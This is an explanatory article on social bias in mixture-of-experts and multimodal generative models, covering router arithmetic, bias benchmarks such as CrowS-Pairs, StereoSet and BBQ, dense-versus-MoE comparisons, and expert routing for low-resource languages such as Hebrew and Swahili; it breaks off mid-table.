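# Bias in mixture-of-experts and multimodal generative models, and how it is audited

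## What are these models, and what does bias mean in them?

A generative model is a neural network that produces text, images, sound or video in response to a request. Developers train it on very large collections of human-made material, which reflect the habits and prejudices of the people who made them. As a result, the model can show social bias, meaning that it portrays or serves social groups in systematically different ways that people judge unfair or harmful.

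Many current models have two features that most earlier models lacked. They contain "experts", which are parallel sub-networks, and use only a few of them for each input. They also learn from images, sound and text together. Either feature could create bias, strengthen bias already in the data, or make no difference. Finding out which requires some knowledge of how the parts work and a clear idea of what researchers compare a model's output with when they call it biased.

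### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Almost all of these models are transformers, which turn each token into a long list of numbers and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each token separately. A dense model runs the whole feed-forward network for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces that network, in some or all layers, with a set of experts and a small learned router that selects a few of them for each token.

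The idea dates from 1991. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, set out the calculation that most later systems follow in some form. The router multiplies the token x by a learned matrix, which yields one raw score, or logit, hᵢ for each expert. A function called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ)

The layer then runs only the k experts with the highest pᵢ and adds up their outputs Eᵢ(x), each multiplied by its own pᵢ:

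y = Σ pᵢEᵢ(x), over the k selected experts

In a layer with four experts and k = 2, the router might give one token the logits 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. Softmax converts these to 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03, so only experts 1 and 2 run for this token. Real experts return long lists of numbers, but if expert 1 returned just 10 and expert 2 returned −2, the layer's output would be 0.61 × 10 − 0.22 × 2, or about 5.65.

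The two weights in that sum add up to only 0.83 because the router gave the remaining probability to experts that did not run. *Mixture-of-Experts* (ElKady, Radwan and Raza, 2026), a technical account from the Vector Institute in Canada, explains that many recent models rescale the selected weights to add up to one. In the example, the weights become 0.73 and 0.27, and the output rises to about 6.8. Without rescaling, the layer would produce a smaller output for a token simply because the router had spread its probability across many experts.

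The router selects experts separately for every token at every MoE layer, so two words in one sentence can go to different experts, and so can the same word in two sentences. Nobody assigns subjects to the experts, and any specialisation arises in training. In the survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, Li (2026) warns against labels such as "mathematics expert" because routing often follows word form, syntax, position or language rather than subject matter.

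Some models add shared experts, which process every token whatever the router selects. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) combined them with a finer division of the other experts. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains how this division keeps the computation per token constant. A layer with 16 experts and k = 2 can become one with 64 experts a quarter of the size, of which eight run. If one of the 64 is shared, the router picks seven from the remaining 63. The shared expert is meant to hold knowledge that all contexts need, so that the others don't each have to learn it. In *DeepSeekMoE*'s tests, setting aside one shared expert improved results on most benchmarks. Shared experts are optional, however, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has none. In models that use one, anything the shared expert has learned can affect every output.

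Without correction, a router tends to favour a few experts. An expert that happens to do well early in training receives more tokens, improves because of them, and then receives still more, while the other experts get too little training to catch up. ElKady and colleagues describe the end state, expert collapse, as a model with 128 experts that effectively uses a handful. Uneven routing can also slow the model down, because developers spread the experts over many processors and one overloaded expert can hold up the entire layer.

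The usual remedy is an extra penalty during training. Fedus and colleagues write it as

loss = α · N · Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens in a batch that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives expert i over the same batch. With four experts and perfectly even traffic, every f and every P equals 0.25, and N times the sum is 1. If expert 1 took every token with an average probability of 0.7, the figure would be 4 × 0.7 = 2.8. Training can't act on f directly, since f comes from a hard choice that has no gradient. It can act on P, and a crowded expert's large f makes its P expensive. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty; after trying values from 0.1 down to 0.00001, Fedus and colleagues settled on 0.01. Their own layer selects a single expert per token. For larger k, f can count each expert's share of all assignments.

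Balancing sends some tokens to experts that suit them less well, and a strong enough penalty eliminates the specialisation that experts are meant to provide. The formula also counts all tokens equally, regardless of their language or whom they describe.

In return, developers get a very large model that takes little computation to run for its size, although they still have to store all of it. The following figures come from Li's comparison of published designs, with the share in use calculated by division.

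| Model | Total parameters | In use per token | Share in use | Routed experts per layer | Selected (k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8×7B (2024) | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion | 28% | 8 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 6% | 256 | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (2025) | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9% | 128 | 8 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3% | 384 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion | 4% | 128 | 4 |

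### Models that work with images and sound

"Multimodal" covers several quite different machines, and bias can enter each of them at a different point.

A contrastive image-text encoder, of which OpenAI's CLIP is the best-known example, consists of one network for images and one for text, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers of the same length. In training, developers take a batch of images with their captions, compute the similarity of every image to every caption, and adjust both networks so that each image ends up closest to its own caption. A batch of 1,000 pairs gives a million comparisons, of which only 1,000 are true matches. After training, one can measure how close a photograph of a face is to the phrase "a doctor". The encoder doesn't generate anything itself, but these measurements make it useful for search and classification, and as a component of larger systems,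 which can inherit the associations it has learned.

Text-to-image models generate pictures from a written prompt. Most use diffusion, which *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (Han, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026) describes. During training, developers add noise to images step by step, and the network learns to reverse the process. To make a new picture, the network starts from random noise and removes a little at a time, while a text encoder converts the prompt into numbers that guide each step. If the prompt asks for a person but leaves out their sex or skin colour, the model still has to depict someone, so it fills in those details from what it learned.

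Generative vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. They commonly join a vision encoder to a language model. The encoder cuts the image into patches and converts them to numbers, a small connecting network translates these into the format of the language model's tokens, and the language model processes image and text tokens in one sequence. If the language model is an MoE, its router must also assign the image tokens to experts. *Positioning the Role of Mixture-of-Expert in Multimodal Learning* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-VL2, Kimi K2.5 and InternVL3.5 among the models with a separate vision encoder in front of an MoE language model.

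Other developers train on several modalities in one network from an early stage. Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 merge text and vision early, according to Zheng and colleagues. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 learns text, images, video and audio under a single training objective, and its router doesn't separate experts by modality. The 12-billion-parameter model in Google's Gemma 4 family has no encoders and takes in raw patches of image and sound.

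Many leading models are therefore both MoE and multimodal. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes a sparse MoE transformer with native support for text, vision and audio. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash derives from Gemini 3 Pro, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), and the image generator Gemini 3.1 Flash Image derives from Flash, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026). So at least one commercial image generator derives from an MoE model. These three cards do not establish the design of newer releases such as Gemini 4 Argon, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists with a date of 13 October 2026.

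Among models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-120b are MoE but handle only text. Gemma 4 is useful for research because Google DeepMind offers both dense and MoE versions, all of which accept images. OpenAI's and Anthropic's main models also accept images, but neither company appears to have said publicly whether those models contain experts, and OpenAI declined to describe GPT-4's architecture when it released the model in 2023. Outsiders can measure bias in such systems but cannot connect it to the architecture.

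### What counts as social bias

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey of how to make large models trustworthy, give a general test of fairness. Choose a score S for a model's responses, which might measure toxicity or correctness. Collect prompts that concern group A and matching prompts that concern group B. By this test the model is fair between the two groups if the average score is the same:

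average of S over prompts about A = average of S over prompts about B

They add that other definitions are just as reasonable. The formula doesn't specify which score to use. Choosing one is the hard part, and the choice depends on the kind of harm one has in mind.

Stereotyping attaches a fixed trait or role to a group. Yang and colleagues give the example of a language model that, when completing sentences, makes a man a car salesman and a woman a nurse. Under-representation means that a group appears too rarely or not at all. The same survey mentions translation systems that turn "the engineer solved the problem" into German with the masculine *der Ingenieur* by default, which leaves out female engineers. Performance disparity means that a model works better for some people than for others. For instance, language identification software misclassifies African American English expressions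 such as "finna" as non-English more often than their standard equivalents.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. An image generator might show as many women as men when asked for surgeons, but still place the women at the edge of the operating table. A speech recogniser might make twice as many errors with one accent as with another without ever producing a stereotype. Readers therefore need to know which harm a single "bias score" measures.

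In the MoE literature, "bias" also has a technical meaning unrelated to social groups. Several recent models, including DeepSeek-V3, balance the load across their experts mainly by adding a number, called a "bias" bᵢ, to each expert's score before the selection. "Bias updates" in a router are changes to this number. According to Li, bᵢ increases slightly when expert i has received fewer tokens than average and decreases slightly when it has received more. In the four-expert example, suppose expert 3 has been idle and its bias has risen to 0.10. Its score for the selection is now 0.24, just above expert 2's 0.22, so the token goes to experts 1 and 3. The weights in the final sum still use the original scores.

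Researchers also use the term "modality bias" for a model's tendency to rely on one kind of input and neglect another. For example, a model may answer that a banana is yellow when the photograph shows a green one. This is a technical fault, but it can have social consequences, because a model that mostly ignores the picture may call a male nurse "she".

### Scores and reference values

CrowS-Pairs is one of a few measures that are common in studies of these models. It consists of paired sentences that differ in a few words, usually the name of a group, so that one expresses a stereotype and the other does so less or not at all. The researcher checks which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. The original method, which Yang and colleagues summarise, compares only the words the two sentences share. It was designed for models that fill in blanks; for models that write from left to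 right, researchers often compare the probability of the whole sentence instead. The stereotype preference is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence scores higher, and 50% is parity.

That percentage ignores how much more likely the stereotyped sentence is, so a pair in which it is barely more likely counts as much as one in which it is a thousand times more likely. The percentage is also noisy. If we treat the 1,508 pairs in the full set as independent, a perfectly neutral model could score anywhere between about 47.5% and 52.5% by chance, so differences of a point or two between models mean little.

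StereoSet adds a check on whether the model understands language at all. Each item offers a stereotyped option, an anti-stereotyped option and a meaningless one. The language modelling score, lms, is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful option to the meaningless one. The stereotype score, ss, is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype, again with 50 as parity. A combined figure rewards both:

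icat = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50

A model with an lms of 90 and an ss of 60 scores 90 × 40 / 50 = 72. A perfect model scores 100, one that chooses at random scores 50, and one that always chooses the stereotype scores zero.

Both tests need access to the probabilities a model assigns to words, which many commercial services withhold. BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, needs only the model's answers. An item might describe a man of 78 and a man of 22 who are both trying out a new phone, and ask which of them found it difficult. The story doesn't say, so the right response is that one can't tell. A second version adds a sentence that gives the answer, which sometimes goes against the stereotype. Researchers report accuracy on both versions and a bias score, which is twice the share of stereotyped answers among those that name a person, minus one. For the ambiguous stories, they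 multiply this score by the error rate. If a model correctly declines to guess in 800 of 1,000 ambiguous stories and gives the stereotyped answer in 150 of the other 200, the score is (2 × 0.75 − 1) × 0.2, or 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1. Scores on any of these tests don't by themselves establish how a model will behave in real use.

For models that make decisions or diagnoses, researchers often borrow a criterion called equalized odds. Among people for whom the correct answer is yes, the model must output yes at the same rate in every group, and the same must hold among people for whom the correct answer is no. Suppose a model that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia detects 90% of the sick patients in group A but 75% of those in group B, and raises a false alarm for 10% of the healthy patients in each group. If half of group A and a tenth of group B are sick, overall accuracy is nearly equal,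 at 90% and 88.5%, but the model misses 2.5 times as large a share of the sick patients in group B.

Measures of representation have no built-in standard of this kind, so someone has to supply one. Suppose an image generator produces 100 pictures of architects and 30 of them show women. The comparison figures below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Reference | Women in the reference | Verdict on an output with 30% women |
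|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | Women are under-represented by 20 points |
| Labour statistics | 40% | The model exaggerates the real imbalance by 10 points |
| Training images of architects | 25% | The model softens the imbalance in its data by 5 points |

The pictures are the same in every row. Yang and colleagues describe the general procedure, which is to count the mentions of each group, turn the counts into proportions, and compute their distance from a baseline distribution. One common distance, total variation, is 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 here. Total variation has no sign, so a reader couldn't tell from the 0.05 alone that this model had moved towards balance.

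Each reference suits a different purpose. Equal shares make sense if the concern is what viewers see when the prompt doesn't specify a group, although no workplace may actually have equal shares. Labour statistics suit a tool meant to depict the world as it is, but they differ between countries and years, and using them treats existing inequality as the norm. Comparing the output with the share in the training data isolates the model's own contribution, which is needed to show that an architecture amplifies bias. Outside auditors can rarely make this comparison because developers rarely release the data.

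It is also the most lenient of the three when the data are lopsided. In one English-German corpus that Yang and colleagues cite, *der Ingenieur* is 75 times as frequent as the feminine *die Ingenieurin*, so the feminine form makes up 1.3% of the mentions. A translation system that always chose the masculine form would differ from the corpus by little more than one percentage point, but from equal shares by 50 percentage points.

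## Is a mixture-of-experts model more biased than a dense one?

The direct way to find out is to train a dense model and an MoE on the same data and give both the same tests. Researchers at Meta did so in 2021 and found the two about equally biased. No later comparison of stereotyping in the two kinds of model appears to be as well controlled.

### One training set, two architectures

In *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*, Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues (2021) trained a series of models on 300 billion tokens of English books, news, Wikipedia and web text. Each MoE had the same number of layers and the same width as a dense counterpart, but every second layer had 512 experts, and the router picked two of them for each token. Each pair used roughly the same amount of computation, though the largest MoE took 30% more to train than its counterpart. The researchers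 scored the models on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet.

| Dense / MoE (total parameters) | CrowS-Pairs stereotype preference, dense / MoE | StereoSet icat, dense / MoE |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million / 15 billion | 61.3 / 61.4 | 77.4 / 81.2 |
| 355 million / 52 billion | 60.9 / 63.9 | 80.5 / 79.7 |
| 1.3 billion / 207 billion | 65.1 / 65.5 | 82.0 / 77.2 |
| 6.7 billion / 1.1 trillion | 67.0 / 65.7 | 76.6 / 77.2 |

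A CrowS-Pairs score of 50 means parity, and a higher icat is better. Artetxe and colleagues call the two architectures comparable, and the table supports this. They add that the MoEs do slightly better on CrowS-Pairs on average, though not significantly. But the four dense models have a slightly better mean overall score, at 63.6 compared with 64.1 for the MoEs.

The results by category for the largest pair show how little it takes to change the verdict.

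| CrowS-Pairs category | Sentence pairs | Dense, 6.7 billion | MoE, 1.1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 516 | 67.6 | 61.8 |
| Gender | 262 | 60.3 | 60.7 |
| Socioeconomic status | 172 | 71.5 | 73.3 |
| Nationality | 159 | 59.1 | 57.2 |
| Religion | 105 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Age | 87 | 62.1 | 66.7 |
| Sexual orientation | 84 | 79.8 | 76.2 |
| Physical appearance | 63 | 74.6 | 79.4 |
| Disability | 60 | 70.0 | 76.7 |
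| Unweighted mean of categories | | 68.7 | 69.5 |
| All pairs together | 1,508 | 67.0 | 65.7 |

The MoE is the more biased model if every category counts equally, but the dense model is more biased if every sentence pair counts equally. Race accounts for the reversal because it supplies a third of the pairs. Converting the percentages back into counts shows that the MoE preferred the stereotype in 30 fewer race pairs than the dense model and in nine more pairs across the other categories combined. The gap of almost five points on physical appearance comes from three sentence pairs.

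Only the race gap is large enough to examine further. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the 5.8-point gap is about twice its standard error, which is borderline statistically significant. But with nine categories, chance would produce at least one gap that large more than a third of the time. The pattern also doesn't hold on StereoSet, where the MoE picked racial stereotypes more often than its dense counterpart at the three smaller sizes.

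Size had a clearer effect than architecture. The CrowS-Pairs score rose by almost six points from the smallest to the largest dense model and by more than four among the MoEs, and the difference between the best and worst scores was statistically significant. In *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, however, Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026) tested three newer model families on BBQ and found that accuracy rose with size while bias followed no simple trend. BBQ and CrowS-Pairs measure different things, so both results can be right.

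The Meta study tested only one MoE design, in English, and that design lacked the shared experts that some later models use. Artetxe and colleagues also conjectured that experts would make bias easier to control, but *Limited Stereotype Control Through Routing Reweighting in MoE Language Models* (2026) found little such control.

### GLaM's even score on pronouns

Du, Huang and colleagues (2022) at Google drew a more hopeful conclusion from their own MoE. *GLaM* describes a family of dense and MoE models, the largest of which has 1.2 trillion parameters and uses 96.6 billion of them per token. They tested this largest model on WinoGender, which measures whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to. In a sentence of this type, such as "The mechanic called the customer because she had finished the repair," the word "she" must mean the mechanic. A model that relied on stereotypes might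 pick the customer, and would be more likely to answer correctly if the pronoun were "he".

GLaM was right on 70.8% of the "he" sentences and 72.5% of the "she" sentences. Its accuracy was 71.7% both on sentences that fit US employment patterns and on those that go against them. GPT-3, OpenAI's dense model from 2020, scored 64.2% on the full set.

Du and colleagues also had the model continue short prompts such as "She was very", 800 times each, and counted the descriptive words. "Pretty" was the most common word for "she" but wasn't in the top ten for "he". They found similar obvious associations for race and religion.

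The two results are compatible because a model can learn a gender association and still override it when a sentence provides enough evidence. The mechanic sentence contains the evidence needed to identify the person, so a model that reads it properly doesn't need to rely on a stereotype about who repairs cars. "She was very" contains no evidence except the pronoun, so the model can only continue with whatever usually followed such words in its training data.

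Equal accuracy is also a weaker result than it sounds. GLaM got more than a quarter of the sentences wrong, about equally often for both pronouns. WinoGender has 240 sentences per pronoun, so the gap between 70.8% and 72.5% is four sentences. That sample is too small to rule out a true gap of several points in either direction.

Du and colleagues suggested that large, sparsely activated models may rely less on superficial correlations. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they compared GLaM with GPT-3, which a different company had trained on different data, rather than with a dense GLaM. They did compare dense and MoE versions on toxicity, using an automatic classifier to rate the models' continuations of prompts from Reddit. Toxicity was fairly consistent across sizes and architectures, except in the smallest MoE model.

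### Newer models from the same family

Later developers have published bias scores for MoEs, but mostly alongside scores for unrelated dense models. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) reported in *Mixtral of Experts* a BBQ accuracy of 56.0% for Mixtral 8×7B and 51.5% for Llama 2 70B, and concluded that Mixtral shows less bias. The two models come from different companies, Mistral and Meta, and differ in training data as well as architecture. Mistral's dense model, Mistral 7B, shares Mixtral's basic architecture apart from the experts and would have been the closer comparison, but it is not in the bias table.

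Comparisons within one model family began to appear in 2026. *Melange* (Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet, 2026) turned ambiguous BBQ stories into synthetic pictures of two people who differ in one respect, such as age or apparent wealth. The model must answer a question such as which of them is out of touch with modern times. The right answer is always "unknown", and the score is the share of questions the model answers that way. *Melange* also tested the models on the original text stories. Three of the model families it tested include an MoE.

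| Family | Model | Parameters in use per token | "Unknown" answers, text | "Unknown" answers, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | Dense | 27 billion | 93.8% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3.6 | MoE | 3 of 35 billion | 95.6% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | Dense | 32 billion | 91.6% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | Dense | 4 billion | 62.5% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | MoE | 3 of 30 billion | 88.6% | 59.9% |
| InternVL3.5 | Dense | 38 billion | 90.9% | 38.4% |
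| InternVL3.5 | Dense | 4 billion | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| InternVL3.5 | MoE | 3 of 30 billion | 91.7% | 78.5% |

The Qwen3.6 pair does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the dense model uses nine times as many parameters on every token as the MoE, and that difference alone could produce the gap. Rezaei and colleagues nevertheless call the pair a controlled comparison, and propose that sparse activation leaves the MoE less capacity for connecting images with language. In InternVL3.5 the order reverses, and the MoE does better than every dense model in its family.

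In the Qwen3-VL rows, the result depends on which dense model the MoE is compared with. The MoE's accuracy on the pictures is 20 points lower than that of the dense model of about the same total size, but 13 points higher than that of the dense model with about as many parameters in use. Both comparisons are legitimate, since the first matches the models on storage and the second on the compute needed to run them.

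The score is also hard to interpret because a model that answered "unknown" to everything would get 100%, and *Melange* has no questions with a definite answer that would expose it. A model might also answer "unknown" because it can't make out the picture. *Melange* checked for this in seven models, none of them an MoE, and they recognised the relevant attribute more than 90% of the time.

Other recent work gives little reason to expect architecture to have a consistent effect on bias. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) reports BBQ gender-bias scores for several models that reason before answering. The MoE Qwen3-30B-A3B scores 0.14, the dense Qwen3.5-27B scores 0.10, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer MoE from the same developer, scores 0.34. The two MoEs differ more from each other than the older one does from the dense model. Among vision-language models, *A Stereotype Content Analysis on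 Color-related Social Bias* (2025) found opposite trends in two systems built on similar language models, and could not separate the effect of architecture from that of size.

Problems in the data can change the result of a comparison even when active parameters are matched. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) compared MoE and dense models this way within the Qwen3.5 family, though it measured emotional support, not social bias. At first, the MoEs did better almost everywhere. After the researchers removed scenarios in which a model's private reasoning had leaked into its replies, the dense model did better in the largest pair.

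None of these recent comparisons controls for training. Outsiders usually can't tell whether two models in one release were trained on the same data in the same proportions, or had the same post-training. Post-training is a particular concern because the same procedure can affect the two architectures differently. When Artetxe and colleagues fine-tuned their models on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, the accuracy of a dense model with 2.7 billion parameters rose from 65.9% to 90.0%, while that of an MoE with 207 billion fell from 70.5% to 42.2%. Training meant to reduce bias might also work better on one architecture than on the other, and a test of the finished models couldn't then separate the effect of the experts from the effect of that training.

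### An experiment that would isolate the architecture

GLaM provides most of the design for testing whether experts themselves create bias. Du and colleagues trained a dense model with 1.7 billion parameters and four MoEs with 32, 64, 128 and 256 experts per MoE layer, all on the same data and with the same learning settings. The MoEs ranged from 20 billion to 105 billion parameters in total, but each used only about 1.9 billion per token. If experts themselves created bias, stereotype scores should rise with the number of experts, but nobody appears to have published such scores for these models.

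Matching the parameters in use still leaves the models unequal in ability. In the Meta study, the largest MoE had a perplexity of 6.8 on held-out text and its dense partner 9.8. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so the MoE predicted text much better, and a model that predicts better may reproduce the stereotypes in its data more faithfully, whatever its architecture. The experiment therefore needs a second, larger dense model whose perplexity equals the MoE's. Comparing the MoE with the smaller dense model would show how putting a fixed computing budget into an MoE affects bias, and comparing it with the larger one would show whether experts affect bias other than by improving prediction.

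Each model also needs several training runs from different random starting values. If two dense models that differ only in their starting values score two points apart on CrowS-Pairs, a two-point gap between a dense model and an MoE is not evidence that the architecture affects bias. This is a good reason to use small models, since few laboratories could afford to train a trillion-parameter MoE five times.

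The number of test items also limits the comparison. With 1,508 pairs and scores near 65%, two models must differ by about 3.4 points for us to distinguish the gap from chance, if we treat their results as independent. The overall gap between Meta's largest models was 1.3 points. Comparing the models' results on each pair makes the test more sensitive, because the results will match on most pairs. If they differed on a fifth of the pairs, an overall gap of about 2.3 points would be enough.

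The researchers should score every model once after pretraining and again after identical post-training, to separate the effects of the two stages. They should also record which experts process which tokens, because *Fairness-Aware Mixture-of-Experts via Subgroup Reweighting and Gate Regularization* (2026) found that routers in face-image classifiers can come to follow sensitive attributes. The tests need to include free text as well as questions with a right answer, since GLaM did well on such questions but showed clear gender associations in free text.

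## How does routing treat groups, languages and modalities with little training data?

An MoE's router learns from its training tokens, which in most language models are mostly English. The balancing penalty counts all tokens equally, so a model can spread tokens evenly across its experts overall while sending almost every token of a rare language to the same few. If this makes the model worse at that language, the disparity its speakers face comes from the architecture as well as the data.

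### How even loads can hide a collapse

Take a layer with four experts that selects one expert per token. Suppose 95% of the tokens are English and spread evenly over the experts, while the other 5% are Swahili and all go to expert 1. Expert 1 then handles 28.75% of all tokens and each of the others 23.75%. If the router's average probabilities match these shares, the sum that the balancing penalty tries to minimise is

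4 × (0.2875² + 3 × 0.2375²) = 1.0075

The sum has a minimum of 1 and would reach 4 if every token in the batch went to expert 1. So the penalty barely rises, even though Swahili tokens can use only a quarter of the layer.

More generally, if a minority with share m of the tokens uses only s of the N experts, and the majority's tokens are spread evenly over all N, the sum exceeds its minimum by m²(N/s − 1). Because m is squared, halving a language's share of the data quarters the penalty for concentrating it on a few experts. In a layer with 128 experts, a language that has 1% of the tokens and uses eight experts adds only 0.0015 to the sum.

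The router can remove even this small excess without moving any Swahili tokens, by sending slightly less of the English to expert 1 (about 21%) and 26.3% to each of the others. Every expert then handles a quarter of the tokens and the sum is 1, so developers who monitor only the total load would see a perfectly balanced layer.

Minority tokens may cluster like this because the router computes its scores from the list of numbers representing each token, so it sends tokens with similar numbers to similar experts. Training adjusts the router mainly to reduce errors on the majority's tokens, which leaves little pressure to tell one Swahili token from another. Measurements are needed to establish whether this happens in real models.

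The usual measure is routing entropy, computed separately for each language or group:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the group's tokens that goes to expert i. An entropy of H bits corresponds to an even spread over 2 to the power H experts. In the example, the entropy of all tokens together is 1.995 bits out of a possible 2, but the entropy of the Swahili tokens is zero.

### Hebrew and Japanese in the last layers

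In *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to Hebrew in two MoEs of about 30 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano. Nemotron mixes MoE layers with other kinds of layers and has a shared expert. They gave each model 1,300 passages, mostly from TED talks, in Hebrew and English separately, and recorded which of the 128 experts in each MoE layer the router selected.

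Through most of Qwen3's 48 layers, routing entropy stayed between about 5.0 and 5.5 bits out of a possible 7, equivalent to routing evenly across 32 to 45 experts. In the last few layers, it dropped sharply for Hebrew, while English tokens were still spread across more experts. Nemotron showed the same pattern, and so did Qwen3 in a repeat test with Japanese.

Bar Joseph and colleagues suggest that this happens at the end of the network because the last layers turn general meaning into the words of a particular language. The model has been trained to do this in far fewer contexts for Hebrew than for English, so it has developed fewer routes. They then examined versions of the models with further training, some with continued pretraining (more next-word prediction on new text) and others with only supervised fine-tuning (normally on example requests and answers).

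| Model and language | Further training | Narrowing in the last layers afterwards | Benchmark average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, Hebrew | Continued pretraining | Smaller, but still there | 61.9 → 62.7 |
| Nemotron, Hebrew | Continued pretraining | Largely gone | 65.6 → 68.0 |
| Nemotron, Hebrew | Supervised fine-tuning | Largely gone | 64.4 → 65.6 |
| Qwen3, Japanese | Continued pretraining | Largely gone | 59.8 → 61.5 |
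| Qwen3, Japanese | Supervised fine-tuning | Unchanged | 75.9 → 76.4 |

The benchmarks differ between rows, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. Continued pretraining was a more reliable fix than fine-tuning, which worked in Nemotron but failed in Qwen3. The two Japanese versions came from different developers who used different data, so the kind of training may not explain the difference.

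The gains in accuracy are hard to attribute to routing. Nemotron's average score rose by 2.4 points after continued pretraining, but almost all of that came from the Israeli trivia test, where its score rose from 58.1 to 72.1. The changes on the other five tests nearly cancelled out. Training on more Hebrew text will teach a model more facts about Israel regardless of how it routes tokens.

The more even routing may also be a result of the balancing penalty. Hebrew made up about 60% of the continued pretraining text, so the penalty now acted mostly on Hebrew tokens and would have spread them over more experts whether or not the model had become better at Hebrew. When Bar Joseph and colleagues switched the penalty off, routing stayed closer to its original state, which fits this explanation.

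They also counted the experts that favoured neither language, meaning that the router gave them an average probability less than 22% higher for one language than for the other. After continued pretraining, this number rose from 56 to 87 of 128 in Qwen3 and from 94 to 127 in Nemotron. These counts are questionable because the researchers averaged each expert's preference over all layers. Expert 5 in one layer is unrelated to expert 5 in the next, so averaging them can hide real preferences. A layer-by-layer comparison avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion, with the similarity between Hebrew and English routing in Nemotron rising from 0.82 to 0.96, where 1 means identical.

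It is also unclear whether scarcity explains the narrowing. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) classes Japanese as a high-resource language in the same Qwen3 model. If scarce data caused the narrowing, Japanese should show less of it than Hebrew, yet the narrowing looks similar in both. Bar Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that differences in how the models split each language into tokens could contribute.

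### Does concentration cause poor performance?

A model might perform badly on a language because it routes that language's tokens to too few experts. Or a lack of training data might separately cause both the poor performance and the narrow routing. Telling these explanations apart requires changing the routing and measuring the effect on performance.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Chen and colleagues called an expert exclusive to a language if that language dominated its traffic, after adjusting for the amount of text in each language. English and Chinese had the most exclusive experts. Languages such as German and French had very few and mainly used experts that other languages used too. Swahili and Bengali relied more on exclusive experts, yet the model did worse in them. Exclusive experts were most common in the early and late layers and rare in the middle.

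The researchers then blocked each language's exclusive experts, one part of the network at a time, and gave the model maths problems in that language.

| Language | Accuracy, nothing blocked | Early layers blocked | Middle layers blocked | Late layers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 54.8% | 6.8% | 48.0% | 20.4% |
| Bengali | 84.8% | 53.6% | 84.0% | 72.4% |
| German | 88.8% | 85.6% | 90.0% | 90.4% |
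| English | 92.8% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.4% |

Swahili depends heavily on its exclusive experts. Blocking them in the early layers caused the model to misread the questions. German's losses may be small because it has few exclusive experts to lose. English also lost little, even though it belongs to the group with the most exclusive experts, probably because the remaining experts include many substitutes for English and few for Swahili. Accuracy doesn't measure all of the damage. When the late experts were blocked, the share of answers to French questions that were in French fell from 88.0% to 3.6%.

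The experts that a rare language uses are necessary, and moving its tokens to other experts can reduce performance. Chen and colleagues tested this by raising the scores of experts associated with English while the model worked on problems in other languages. In the middle layers, this raised Swahili accuracy from 52.8% to 60.0%. The accuracy figures move in steps of 0.8 points, which implies a test of 125 questions, so Swahili gained nine correct answers. Bengali gained one and Japanese none. In the early and late layers, the same intervention consistently reduced performance. Hebrew and Japanese routing narrows in the late layers, so a developer probably can't repair the narrowing just by redirecting tokens in a trained model.

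When routing is changed during training, the experts can adapt to it. In *Overcoming Data Imbalances with Expert Selection Biases*, Tarun, Meister and Bosselut (2026) propose COAX, a method that reuses DeepSeek-V3's selection biases but makes them depend on the token's language instead of the expert's recent traffic. Each language has a set of preferred experts, and COAX adds 0.03 to their scores for tokens in that language. A token can still go to a different expert if that expert's score is high enough. After training, developers can remove the biases and run the model as usual.

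The developer decides how many preferred experts each language gets, and the proportion need not match the language's share of the data. A language with 1% of the tokens might have 4 preferred experts out of 128, or 3.1%. Tarun and colleagues trained models of three sizes on 10 billion tokens in four languages, with and without COAX, and repeated each comparison with four or five sets of random starting values. The table gives the change in prediction loss on unseen text, with the additions removed, and negative figures mean improvement.

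| Language | Share of training tokens | 345 million parameters | 3 billion | 10.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
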